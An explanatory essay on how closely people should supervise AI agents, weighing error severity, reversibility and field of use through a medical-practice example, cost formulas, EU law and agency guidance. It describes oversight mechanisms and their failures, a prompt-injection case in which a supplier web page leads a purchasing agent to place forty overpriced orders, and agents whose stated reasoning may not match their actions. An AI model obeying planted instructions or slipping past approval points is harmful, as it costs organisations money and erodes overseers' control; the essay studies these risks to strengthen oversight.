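# Matching human oversight of AI agents to the field of use and the severity of possible errors

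## What oversight of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, describes agents as software that contains one or more AI models and operates and acts within an environment. For safety, the difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent can act on its own errors. If a chatbot gets a fact wrong, somebody has to act on it before harm follows, but an agent may already have sent a letter or moved money because of the same error.

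Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system and stepping in when needed to reduce harm. The person who does this is the supervisor. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must give someone the task and train them for it. A receptionist who notices a strange email by chance does not meet this condition. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

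An agent can take hundreds of actions in a working day, and no one can examine them all closely, so someone has to decide which ones to review and how closely. The European Commission, in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), observed that an unsuitable book recommendation is far less dangerous than a misdiagnosed cancer and could be supervised less strictly. It is harder to decide how much supervision is needed for actions between these extremes, or for agents that do both trivial and dangerous work in the same hour.

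### An agent in a medical practice

Suppose a medical practice hands its office work to an agent. In one morning the agent sorts the incoming mail, moves some appointments, pays £20,000 to a new supplier and changes the dose in a patient's medication record. These tasks differ in severity, which is how much harm an error would do, including how hard the harm would be to undo. They also differ in reversibility, which is whether someone can undo the action and how difficult or expensive that would be. Finally, they differ in what a person needs to know to spot a mistake.

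A letter in the wrong folder usually takes a few seconds to move back, and anyone who knows the office can see that it is in the wrong place. But if nobody notices an urgent test result among the advertising, the letter can still be refiled later, while the delay to treatment cannot be undone. Appointments are similar. The practice can correct a booking error until the appointment time has passed, and most errors only annoy a patient or leave a doctor idle. A receptionist can easily spot a double booking but may not know that a particular patient cannot safely wait three weeks.

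The direct loss from the payment is capped, but getting the money back depends on the bank and on whether the recipient has already moved it. The supervisor needs to know whether the practice ordered anything, and whether the account belongs to the supplier or to someone who forged the invoice. Medical training doesn't help answer these questions, and the supervisor probably has to make a phone call, because the agent may have seen only the invoice.

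The medication record is technically the easiest of all to correct, because one edit restores the old dose. But if a patient has already taken the wrong dose for a week, the edit can't undo the harm, which can be fatal. Only someone with clinical training and access to the patient's history can tell a mistaken change from a sensible one, while the office manager would see only that one number had replaced another.

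### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a supervisor is effective if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much causal power a supervisor needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applications it may be enough that staff can disregard its output and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options" that only seem to give the supervisor influence, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

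Epistemic access means that the supervisor knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be far from complete. With an agent, much of it has to come from the action log, the record of the steps the agent took and the tools it used. Some may come from the agent's stated reasoning, the text in which it sets out its thinking, but this text may not match what drove its actions. Explainability is the broader term for how well a person can find out what an agent did and why, so as to check whether it was right. The supervisor's training also matters. For example, a doctor who knows a disease well is better able to notice a wrong diagnosis of it.

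Self-control means that the supervisor can choose a course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep or the job itself can take it away. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails even if the supervisor is conscientious.

Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the blatant case of a racist supervisor who overturns a system's high rankings of applicants of colour. A more ordinary case is a supervisor who has to file a report after every override and lets a doubtful output through because stopping it would be hard to justify.

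In this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this idea. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns how participants felt and does not show that a real choice makes people better at catching errors.

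All of this comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given context. The medical practice has to decide that for each task, because someone who knows just enough to supervise the mail would know too little to supervise prescriptions safely.

### What an organisation can vary

Timing is one choice. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes oversight in advance, in real time and after the fact. In advance, the practice might bar the agent from paying any account that is new to its books. In real time, someone watches the agent and can step in at once. After the fact, someone reads yesterday's log and changes what the agent will do tomorrow. If the agent holds its payments until the manager reviews them at five o'clock, the paper counts this as real-time oversight with a delay, because the manager can still stop each payment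 before it takes effect. Some actions, such as automatic emergency braking, happen too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, but someone can adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures taken before or during an action, and reserves "oversight" for governance and for inspection afterwards. Most writers use "oversight" more loosely, but the distinction is useful because oversight that aims to prevent harm always needs some means of control, since even a perfect log cannot stop an action.

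Oversight can also cover more or less of the agent's work at a time. A supervisor in the practice might examine one action (a dose change), one plan (how to rearrange the week when a doctor falls ill), one case (everything the agent did for one patient) or the whole deployment since January. A review is one examination of one action, plan or result, which the reviewer can then stop or change. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow the system's behaviour over many tasks and may retrain it. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

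Reviewing the larger units can reveal problems that are not visible in the smaller ones. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where a working group on software that matches applicants to jobs distinguished individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. Suppose the practice's agent gives slightly later appointments to patients who need an interpreter. Each change looks harmless, so a supervisor could review them one at a time for a year without noticing the pattern, which would be visible in the totals.

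Oversight also includes a choice about the share of cases that people examine. They may examine every output or a sample, either routinely or only when an affected person asks. An automated check, meaning a program or AI model that approves, blocks or escalates an agent's actions, can select the cases that reach a human. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under fifteen seconds per answer. Many participants set out to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. These were small design workshops, so they show how the work feels, not how many errors people miss. Examining more cases helps only if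 the detection rate, the share of wrong actions that a review catches and stops in time, does not fall much as the number of cases grows. Wrong actions that are not stopped add to the remaining loss, the expected harm per action after review.

The last component is who supervises the agent and what they may do. Gaube and colleagues mention operators, domain experts, developers and compliance officers. Supervisors may be allowed to flag or escalate a case, correct an output, or halt or redesign the system. It is easy to give these powers to the wrong person. A doctor who can recognise a bad dose change may not have permission to stop the agent, while the office manager who does have permission cannot recognise the mistake. Langer and colleagues record that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority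 for it. The same person must have all three, or at least the people who have them must talk to each other.

### From general to individualised oversight

Together, these choices form a range from general to individualised oversight. In general oversight, people monitor an agent through totals, samples, alarms and limits, without examining each case. For the mail, that could mean a weekly count of misfiled letters and an alarm when a hospital letter sits unopened for a day. In individualised oversight, a person examines a single action, plan or case, using rules fitted to that agent and task. For medication, a doctor could check each proposed change against the patient's notes, following rules written for that class of drug. A practice would normally use both at once, for different tasks.

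Policy documents describe much the same range with three terms. In the European Commission's definitions, a human in the loop intervenes in the system's every decision cycle, which the Commission considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system's operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

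Human-in-the-loop oversight is at the individualised end of the range, at least when the person really looks at the case. Human-on-the-loop oversight covers a long stretch of the range, from someone who watches a single agent live to someone who reads a weekly summary. Human-in-command oversight is at the general end because it applies to the whole deployment. It also differs in kind from the other two, since whoever is in command decides how much discretion people keep in each situation. In the practice, the partners who own it would decide where on the range everyone else works.

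Baum and Laux replace the spatial metaphor, which they think hides the important point, with a causal test. A human in the loop is a gate, meaning that no output occurs without them. A human on the loop is a switch, meaning that the process runs by default but they can redirect it. The test applies to each decision process separately. The same car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroute around traffic without it. Likewise, the practice could use a gate for payments but only a switch for appointments.

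### Why approving every action can fail to be oversight

A gate, which holds every action until a person approves it, can let errors through even though it looks like the strictest arrangement available. An office manager might have two hundred approval requests to clear before lunch, one of them for a change to a patient's dose. The manager has causal power, since a refusal would stop the action, but lacks epistemic access. The request shows only the old and new doses, and the manager could not interpret the patient's history even if it were attached. By the second hour, the manager is no longer paying close attention. If the partners also judge the manager by how quickly the queue empties, the manager's intentions no longer fit the task either. The wrong dose then goes through as it would have without the gate, but with the manager's approval on record.

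Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves every decision without genuine judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include humans "to check a box" but were not designed to respect their judgment. Such an arrangement can be worse than useless. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

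The same problem arises in law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", so perfunctory human approval could be enough to avoid the restriction. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux consider the stronger protection. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people outside the decision chain, because they regard anyone whose approval the process needs as part of that process. That definition seems too strict, since a doctor who reads the notes and then refuses a dose change has reduced harm, whatever the role is called. But they are right that a person who both takes part in decisions and oversees them faces a conflict. Their remedy is an independent supervisor at another level who looks at patterns, which even a small practice could arrange.

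### From levels of automation to levels of autonomy

The idea that control comes in degrees is much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels that run from human control to full automation. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for design. By 1983, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* was already describing jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

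Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by applying it separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An agent could then collect and summarise a patient's results with no human involvement while a doctor still chose the dose. Baum and Laux single out the step from level 5, where the computer acts only if the human approves, to level 6, where it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. If the supervisor is away, a payment is held at level 5 but goes out at level 6 once the time runs out.

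*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* focuses on the user rather than the machine. It defines five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user, which is the person or other AI system that makes the request.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs all the work |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the user | Edits the plan, takes over at any time |
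| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asks for advice | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Removes the obstacle, approves or refuses |
| Observer | Works entirely alone | Reads the activity log, uses an emergency off-switch |

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. However, the roles describe only the user, and other people may also supervise the agent. The table does not include, for example, a doctor who inspects the log on Fridays.

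The essay also lists open problems at each level, and those at the approver level matter most to the practice. One is rubber-stamping, for the reasons above. Another is that the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If it treats a dose change as a clerical edit, it won't ask the doctor, who then has no chance to refuse the change.

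## The case for setting oversight by the severity of errors

The medical practice could decide how closely to review each task by asking how much harm an error could do. The argument for this starts from the fact that a small part of an agent's work accounts for most of the possible harm. The table describes a day on which the practice's agent takes 300 actions. All the figures are invented, and each loss is an average over the errors the agent might make at that task.

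| Task | Actions per day | Chance that an action is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss per action | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 250 | 2% | £5 | £0.10 | £25 |
| Appointment | 45 | 1% | £60 | £0.60 | £27 |
| Payment | 1 | 0.5% | £20,000 | £100 | £100 |
| Medication | 4 | 0.2% | £500,000 | £1,000 | £4,000 |

The payment and the four dose changes account for almost 99% of the expected loss. A supervisor with an hour could spend twelve seconds on each of the 300 actions, or twelve minutes on each of those five. Twelve seconds is too short to phone a supplier or read a patient's notes, so spreading the hour evenly would prevent very little harm.

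Reviewing everything would also bring back the problem of the office manager who approves two hundred requests without really looking. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) want researchers to treat human judgment as a scarce resource and to study where it does the most good. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that an agent asks for approval too rarely and causes irreversible damage.

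Severity is also fairly easy to use as a rule, because a supervisor can often tell from the type of action roughly how bad an error could be, without knowing why the agent chose it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions an agent in finance can take into twelve classes by consequence and reversibility. Looking up a transaction has no side effects, and a draft for a person to read is fully reversible. Releasing a payment is irreversible, and so is filing a report with a regulator, which also has legal effect. A bank can apply such a list before it has any record of how the agent behaves.

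### How current guidance grades oversight

The 2026 Singapore Consensus states the principle in general terms. It came out of an AI safety meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, and its more than 100 contributors included people from AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points instead of approving every action, and that organisations choose these points according to "the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action".

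The Consensus lists four forms of oversight: approval before an action, live monitoring by someone who can step in, review of actions in batches, and AI-assisted oversight. It does not tie each form to a level of severity. The organisation that deploys the agent has to choose the combination, while the developer has to build the points at which the agent pauses for a person. In a medical practice, prior approval would suit payments and dose changes, while someone could review a batch of sorted letters once a week. A more specific example in the Consensus is OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, made them watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

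Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives more concrete triggers in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything that users have asked to approve themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount. Unlike the other triggers, unusual behaviour makes an error more likely without making it more harmful. The framework also varies the form of approval. A person might accept or refuse a routine request, edit a complicated plan, or write down a reason before deciding on a high-risk action.

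IMDA describes how the Chinese company Tencent sets oversight by severity in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command, an instruction that goes straight to the operating system, can last permanently for a project. This is odd if oversight is meant to match severity, because a shell command can do much more damage than an edit to one file. Tencent partly compensates with an automated check that requires fresh approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones before.

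*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. According to TechInformed, the agencies' examples of actions that need human approval include resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records.

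Almost all of this guidance mentions reversibility, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks it as the most important of five criteria for how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". If someone can put a misfiled letter back, the loss is the minute this takes plus any harm from the delay. But an action is reversible only if somebody has made it so. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) presents a program that sorts an agent's proposed actions into five classes of reversibility and by default asks for approval in three of them. The program does not create the backups that recovery may depend on, so the organisation has to supply them. The paper also treats reversibility as something to consider alongside severity, not instead of it. This fits the practice's dose changes, where the record is easy to correct but the harm may not be.

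### When a review is worth its cost

The principle becomes more useful with some arithmetic. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let d be the detection rate of the review and c its cost. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the practice pays c and still loses p·L·(1−d) on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The review is therefore worth its cost when

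c + p·L·(1−d) < p·L,

which simplifies to

p·L·d > c.

The left-hand side is the loss that the review prevents, counting only errors that the reviewer stops in time. If an agent asks for approval after it has done something irreversible, d is zero however carefully the reviewer looks. Zhu and Cai describe such a request as notification rather than control.

The cost c includes delays as well as wages. While a doctor checks a dose change, other patients wait. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workplaces where people check AI drafts, values a reviewer's time by the delay it causes to everything else in the queue. Reviewers also stop some correct actions. If a doctor wrongly blocks 2% of correct dose changes and each needless delay costs £100, this adds about £2 to the average cost of a review.

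If staff time costs £2 a minute, including the delay to other work, a nine-minute review of a dose change costs £20 once wrongly blocked changes are included. A five-minute phone call about a payment costs £10, half a minute on an appointment costs £1, and fifteen seconds on a letter costs 50p. Checking appointments and letters would not be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught every error, since checking an appointment would cost £1 to prevent an expected loss of 60p. The payment review is worthwhile if it catches more than one error in ten, and the medication review if it catches more than one in fifty.

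*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and concludes that one confidence threshold will not generally suit every field on a document. In the practice's case, with a perfect reviewer, checking is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds c/L, which is 10% for letters, 1.7% for appointments, 0.05% for payments and 0.004% for dose changes. An agent with 99.9% accuracy on every task would therefore be good enough to sort the mail without review, but not to pay suppliers.

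AI reviewers may already follow something like this rule when they know the figures. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which 540 separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked AI drafts. The prompt gave the time lost as three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error, so checking every line was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. Reviewers who knew the true error rate mostly checked either nothing or everything, and switched near the break-even point. This was not quite optimal, because checking part of a draft also had some value. A real supervisor would have to estimate the error rate, which the experimenters set.

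### When an action is acceptable after review

A review can easily pass this test and still let through more harm than the practice can accept, because the test compares two costs and puts no limit on the loss that remains. A second test supplies the limit. Let T be the highest expected loss per action that the practice will tolerate. The action is acceptable after review when

p·L·(1−d) ≤ T.

Dividing by p·L and rearranging gives the detection rate that the reviewer must reach:

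d ≥ 1 − T/(p·L).

If p·L is no greater than T, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the action is acceptable without review. T can be based on how much loss the practice accepted when people did the same work. Here the partners set it at £50, another invented figure.

| Task | Expected loss without review | Cost of review | Detection rate at which review pays | Detection rate needed to meet the tolerance |
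|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | £0.10 | £0.50 | Never pays | No review needed |
| Appointment | £0.60 | £1 | Never pays | No review needed |
| Payment | £100 | £10 | Above 0.1 | At least 0.5 |
| Medication | £1,000 | £20 | Above 0.02 | At least 0.95 |

If the doctor who reviews dose changes catches 80% of the wrong ones, each £20 review prevents £800 of expected loss. The possible harm justifies the review, but the review does not make the action acceptable, because the remaining £200 of expected loss is four times what the partners tolerate. For the payment, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is good enough, as only £20 of expected loss remains.

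The partners could add a second doctor. If this doctor also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first, only 4% of wrong changes get through and the remaining loss falls to £40. The second doctor adds little if both rely on the same misleading summary. The partners could also reduce the possible loss by letting the agent change doses only within a range where mistakes are rarely dangerous. If that cut the average loss from £500,000 to £50,000, a reviewer would need to catch only half the errors.

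The easiest solution would be to raise T to £200. Lonkar guards against this by fixing the limits on remaining errors before testing begins. If no threshold for sending cases to a person meets those limits within the available review capacity, the system does not qualify for autonomous processing, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The practice would also have to stop people from splitting actions to get round the limit. Two payments of £10,000 have an expected loss of £50 each and would both pass without review, although together they put the same £20,000 at risk, so the test should apply to the whole invoice.

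The second test depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, examined 496 policies for deciding which cases go to a person. When the paper lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80, the average share of cases going to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. No policy that let the agent handle any cases alone exceeded a reliability of 0.775, and 311 policies sent every case to a person. Both success rates are assumptions, so the result doesn't show how often reviewers in real offices catch errors.

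### How severity affects the length of a review

So far a review has either happened or not, but reviewers can also spend more or less time on it. In *Queue & AI*, the chance that an error escapes falls exponentially with the time r that the reviewer spends. In the symbols used above, with θ for the cost of a minute and κ for how quickly the reviewer finds errors, the total cost is

θ·r + p·L·e^(−κr).

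Setting the derivative to zero gives the best review time, r* = (1/κ)·ln(κ·p·L/θ). If this is not positive, the action is not worth reviewing. With θ at £2 and κ at 0.5, both invented, the payment should get 6.4 minutes of review and the dose change 11 minutes, while letters and appointments should get none. The dose change has ten times the expected loss of the payment but should get less than twice the time, because a reviewer finds fewer errors with each extra minute.

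At the best review time, the remaining loss is θ/κ, which is £4 for both the payment and the dose change. This assumes that a reviewer with enough time finds every error, in which case the practice could deal with very severe errors by spending a few more minutes on them. *Queue & AI* also considers errors that no amount of time reveals. If a tenth of the wrong dose changes look sensible given the patient's notes, at least £100 of expected loss remains however long the doctor reads, and the action fails the second test. The same proportion of undetectable errors in payments would add only £10 to the remaining loss.

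*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on information security to agents. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. The exponential model of review time gives exactly the same limit. For the practice, this means spending at most 4p on reviewing a letter, 22p on an appointment and £370 on a dose change.

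### When errors spread

The two tests treat each error separately, although one error can lead to many. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a manufacturer's purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains text that says to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The company overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees per order, which doesn't look severe, but the forty orders together could cost it more than 330,000 rupees extra.

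Their model captures this with four quantities. Let a be the share of actions that the agent takes without review, and c_r the cost of reviewing one action. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action when errors do not spread, which is the same as p·L above. Finally, let β measure how much this harm grows as more actions go unreviewed. The expected cost per action is

C(a) = c_r·(1−a) + h·a·(1+β·a).

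The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the harm from actions that nobody reviewed. If β is zero, the cost changes in a straight line with a, so the best policy is to review everything when h is greater than c_r and nothing when it is smaller. This is the first test with a perfect reviewer. If β is positive, the slope of the cost is −c_r + h + 2βh·a, and setting it to zero gives the best unreviewed share:

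a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh).

The second derivative, 2βh, is positive, so this is a minimum. The organisation should review everything if the formula gives a number below 0, and nothing if it gives a number above 1.

The book works through three agents with β at 1.5. For a high-stakes agent, whose expected harm exceeds the cost of review, the formula gives a negative value, so the book correctly sets the best unreviewed share at 0. Its answer of 0.08 for a medium-stakes agent, with h at 0.8 of c_r, is also right. For a low-stakes agent, the book gives 0.78 and describes the harm as a third of the review cost, but a third gives 0.67. A share of 0.78 requires h to be 0.3 of c_r, so the book probably rounded the ratio in the text. The book also concludes that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread, even if the harm per action is below the review cost. With β at 1.5, however, under the formula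 it is best to leave every action unreviewed once h is a quarter of c_r or less.

The model changes the answer only for appointments, which did not justify any review under the first test but now do. Errors too small to justify review individually can do enough harm together to justify it, because a wrong booking can displace another patient, whom the agent then moves into a third patient's slot. With h at 60p, c_r at £1 and β at 1.5, the best unreviewed share is 0.22, so someone should review about 78% of the changes. This costs 96p per change on average, compared with £1.50 if nobody reviews any. Sorting mail still needs no review, because the expected harm is only a fifth of the review cost, and payments and dose changes still need review every time.

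These numbers are only illustrations. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, and β may differ greatly between an appointment book and a purchasing system. They also set a to zero wherever the law requires a person to decide, whatever the cost.

A more basic limitation is that the model assumes reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d, and the errors they miss do not spread, the numerator of the formula becomes c_r − h·d. With d at 0.5, the best unreviewed share for the medium-stakes agent rises from 0.08 to 0.25. An organisation that only wanted to minimise cost would therefore review less if its reviewers were poor, which makes economic sense but leaves more harm. This is another reason to keep a separate limit on the remaining loss.

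### Losses that nobody can price

All these calculations depend on L, and £500,000 for a wrong dose is at best a rough average of cases that range from a day of nausea to a death. The first test is not very sensitive to this figure. If the doctor catches 80% of errors, the £20 review would still be worthwhile even if the true loss were almost forty times smaller. The second test is more sensitive. If the true loss is £1 million, the doctor has to catch 97.5% of errors instead of 95%, and so can miss only half as many.

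The amount of review also depends on whose losses the practice counts. If the partners count only the compensation they might have to pay, L falls and they review less, but patients face the same danger. Economists call harm to people outside an arrangement an externality, and Darapaneni and colleagues extend the idea to agents, whose actions can hurt people who never agreed to delegate anything. Grading oversight by severity is defensible only if L includes the harm to those people.

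It may be impossible to put even a rough figure on the worst errors. Suppose the agent has permission to delete the practice's entire patient database and its backups. The loss might be £5 million or £500 million, depending on which treatments went wrong before staff could reconstruct the records. If the loss were £50 million and a reviewer caught 95% of errors, the chance of a wrong deletion before review would have to be at most 1 in 50,000 to meet the £50 tolerance.

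The practice could not show from experience that its error rate was this low. Lonkar cites a rule of thumb that, after n independent trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 1 in 50,000 would therefore take 150,000 trials without an error, or 1.5 million if the loss were ten times larger. Trials that resemble one another count for less, so the real number would be higher.

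Defenders of grading by severity can reply that severity itself justifies a fixed prohibition on such actions. Under the second test, the required detection rate approaches 1 as L grows, and at some point no reviewer can reach it. The partners only need to judge that losing the database would be too costly for any available review to make the risk acceptable, which is much easier than estimating whether the loss would be £5 million or £500 million.

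*A Two-Dimensional Framework* puts prohibitions first in the order of checks. A program blocks forbidden actions unconditionally, then allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. A tired supervisor therefore cannot approve a forbidden action by mistake. The six cybersecurity agencies similarly recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules and constraints that the agent cannot override. For higher-risk actions, IMDA advises organisations to build the restriction into the tools instead of relying on an instruction to the agent. In practice, the agent's account would have no permission to delete the database.

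A prohibition can also cover only part of an action. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and the hardware that processes the agent's actions blocks anything outside the authorised limits. Because the company knows the most the agent can send, it can again estimate the cost of the errors that remain possible.

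Fixed prohibitions also have weaknesses. An agent that cannot delete a record may still be able to overwrite every field in it, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that several agents together can have capabilities that none of them has alone. A person also has to do the forbidden task, and may make mistakes. This is a minor drawback when the task is deleting a database, because the practice rarely needs to do that and never urgently.

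Requiring approval is a bigger drawback where delay is dangerous. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that when an action must happen faster than a competent person could review it, approving each action is impossible, and the organisation has to choose between looser supervision and not automating the action. If a manufacturer recalls a drug on a Saturday night, letting an agent suspend the affected prescriptions might deprive patients of a medicine they need, while forbidding it to do so might leave them taking a contaminated one. The partners would then have to estimate both harms after all, or pay for a doctor to be on call.

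## The case for setting oversight by field of use

The tests based on expected loss treat two actions alike if errors in them are equally likely and would cause equal losses. Suppose the practice's agent pays a supplier £20,000, and a bank's agent refuses someone a £20,000 loan. The office manager can find out with a phone call if the payment was a mistake, but the bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. It can therefore identify the loans it should have refused but not the ones it should have granted. A refusal can also be wrong even though the forecast behind it is accurate, for example if the agent relied on the applicant's ethnic origin. And in the EU the applicant can often demand that a person reconsider, whereas the supplier has no such right.

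People who favour setting oversight by field think differences like these should determine how agents are supervised, even where the sums are the same.

### What the field decides

Estimating the chance that an action is wrong requires first defining "wrong", and the definition depends on the field. A shop may guess from people's purchases that they are ill and advertise vitamins to them. An insurer that raises their premiums based on the same guess may be breaking the law, however accurate the guess is.

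Fields also differ in who can recognise an error. Medicine has doctors and pharmacists, who trained for years to spot a bad prescription and can lose their licences if they don't. No comparable profession checks whether an agent has ranked job applicants fairly, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The time available to catch an error varies even more. A driverless car may have to brake within a second. A patient takes a repeat prescription over weeks or months, so a doctor who notices a problem on the third day can still prevent some of the harm.

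Finally, the affected person may have a right to a human decision. Rejected applicants may want someone to hear their side even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

Someone who prefers to set oversight by severity could reply that the formulas already cover most of this. If nobody can recognise an error, or there is no time to stop it, the detection rate is low and the remaining loss is high. This is correct for reviewers and time, where the field is only a convenient way of estimating the same quantities. The reply is less convincing for the definition of an error, because the calculation can't begin without one. It fails for the right to a human decision, because even if the bank added a price for the applicant's indignity to the loss, it could ignore the right whenever review became expensive enough.

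### How the EU lists high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this idea on a large scale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe two ways an AI system can become high-risk, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. Or its developer can intend it for a use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

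The size of the possible loss does not directly affect whether an agent is high-risk under EU law. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk on that basis, but becomes so if it assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk from the start. If the medical practice were in an EU country and asked its agent to shortlist applicants for a receptionist's job, the agent would become high-risk, although a poor shortlist would probably do less harm than a £20,000 payment to a fraudster. Software that changes doses would probably also be high-risk, as a medical device.

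Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so severity still matters after a system's field of use has brought it under the rules. Developers build some of the measures into the system and leave others to the organisation that uses it. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

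None of this requires a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users. The second check adds little if both people trust the same misleading match score.

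These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU postponed them in June 2026. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can therefore use an agent to screen CVs today without complying with Article 14, but it must still follow data protection law.

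### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

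An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

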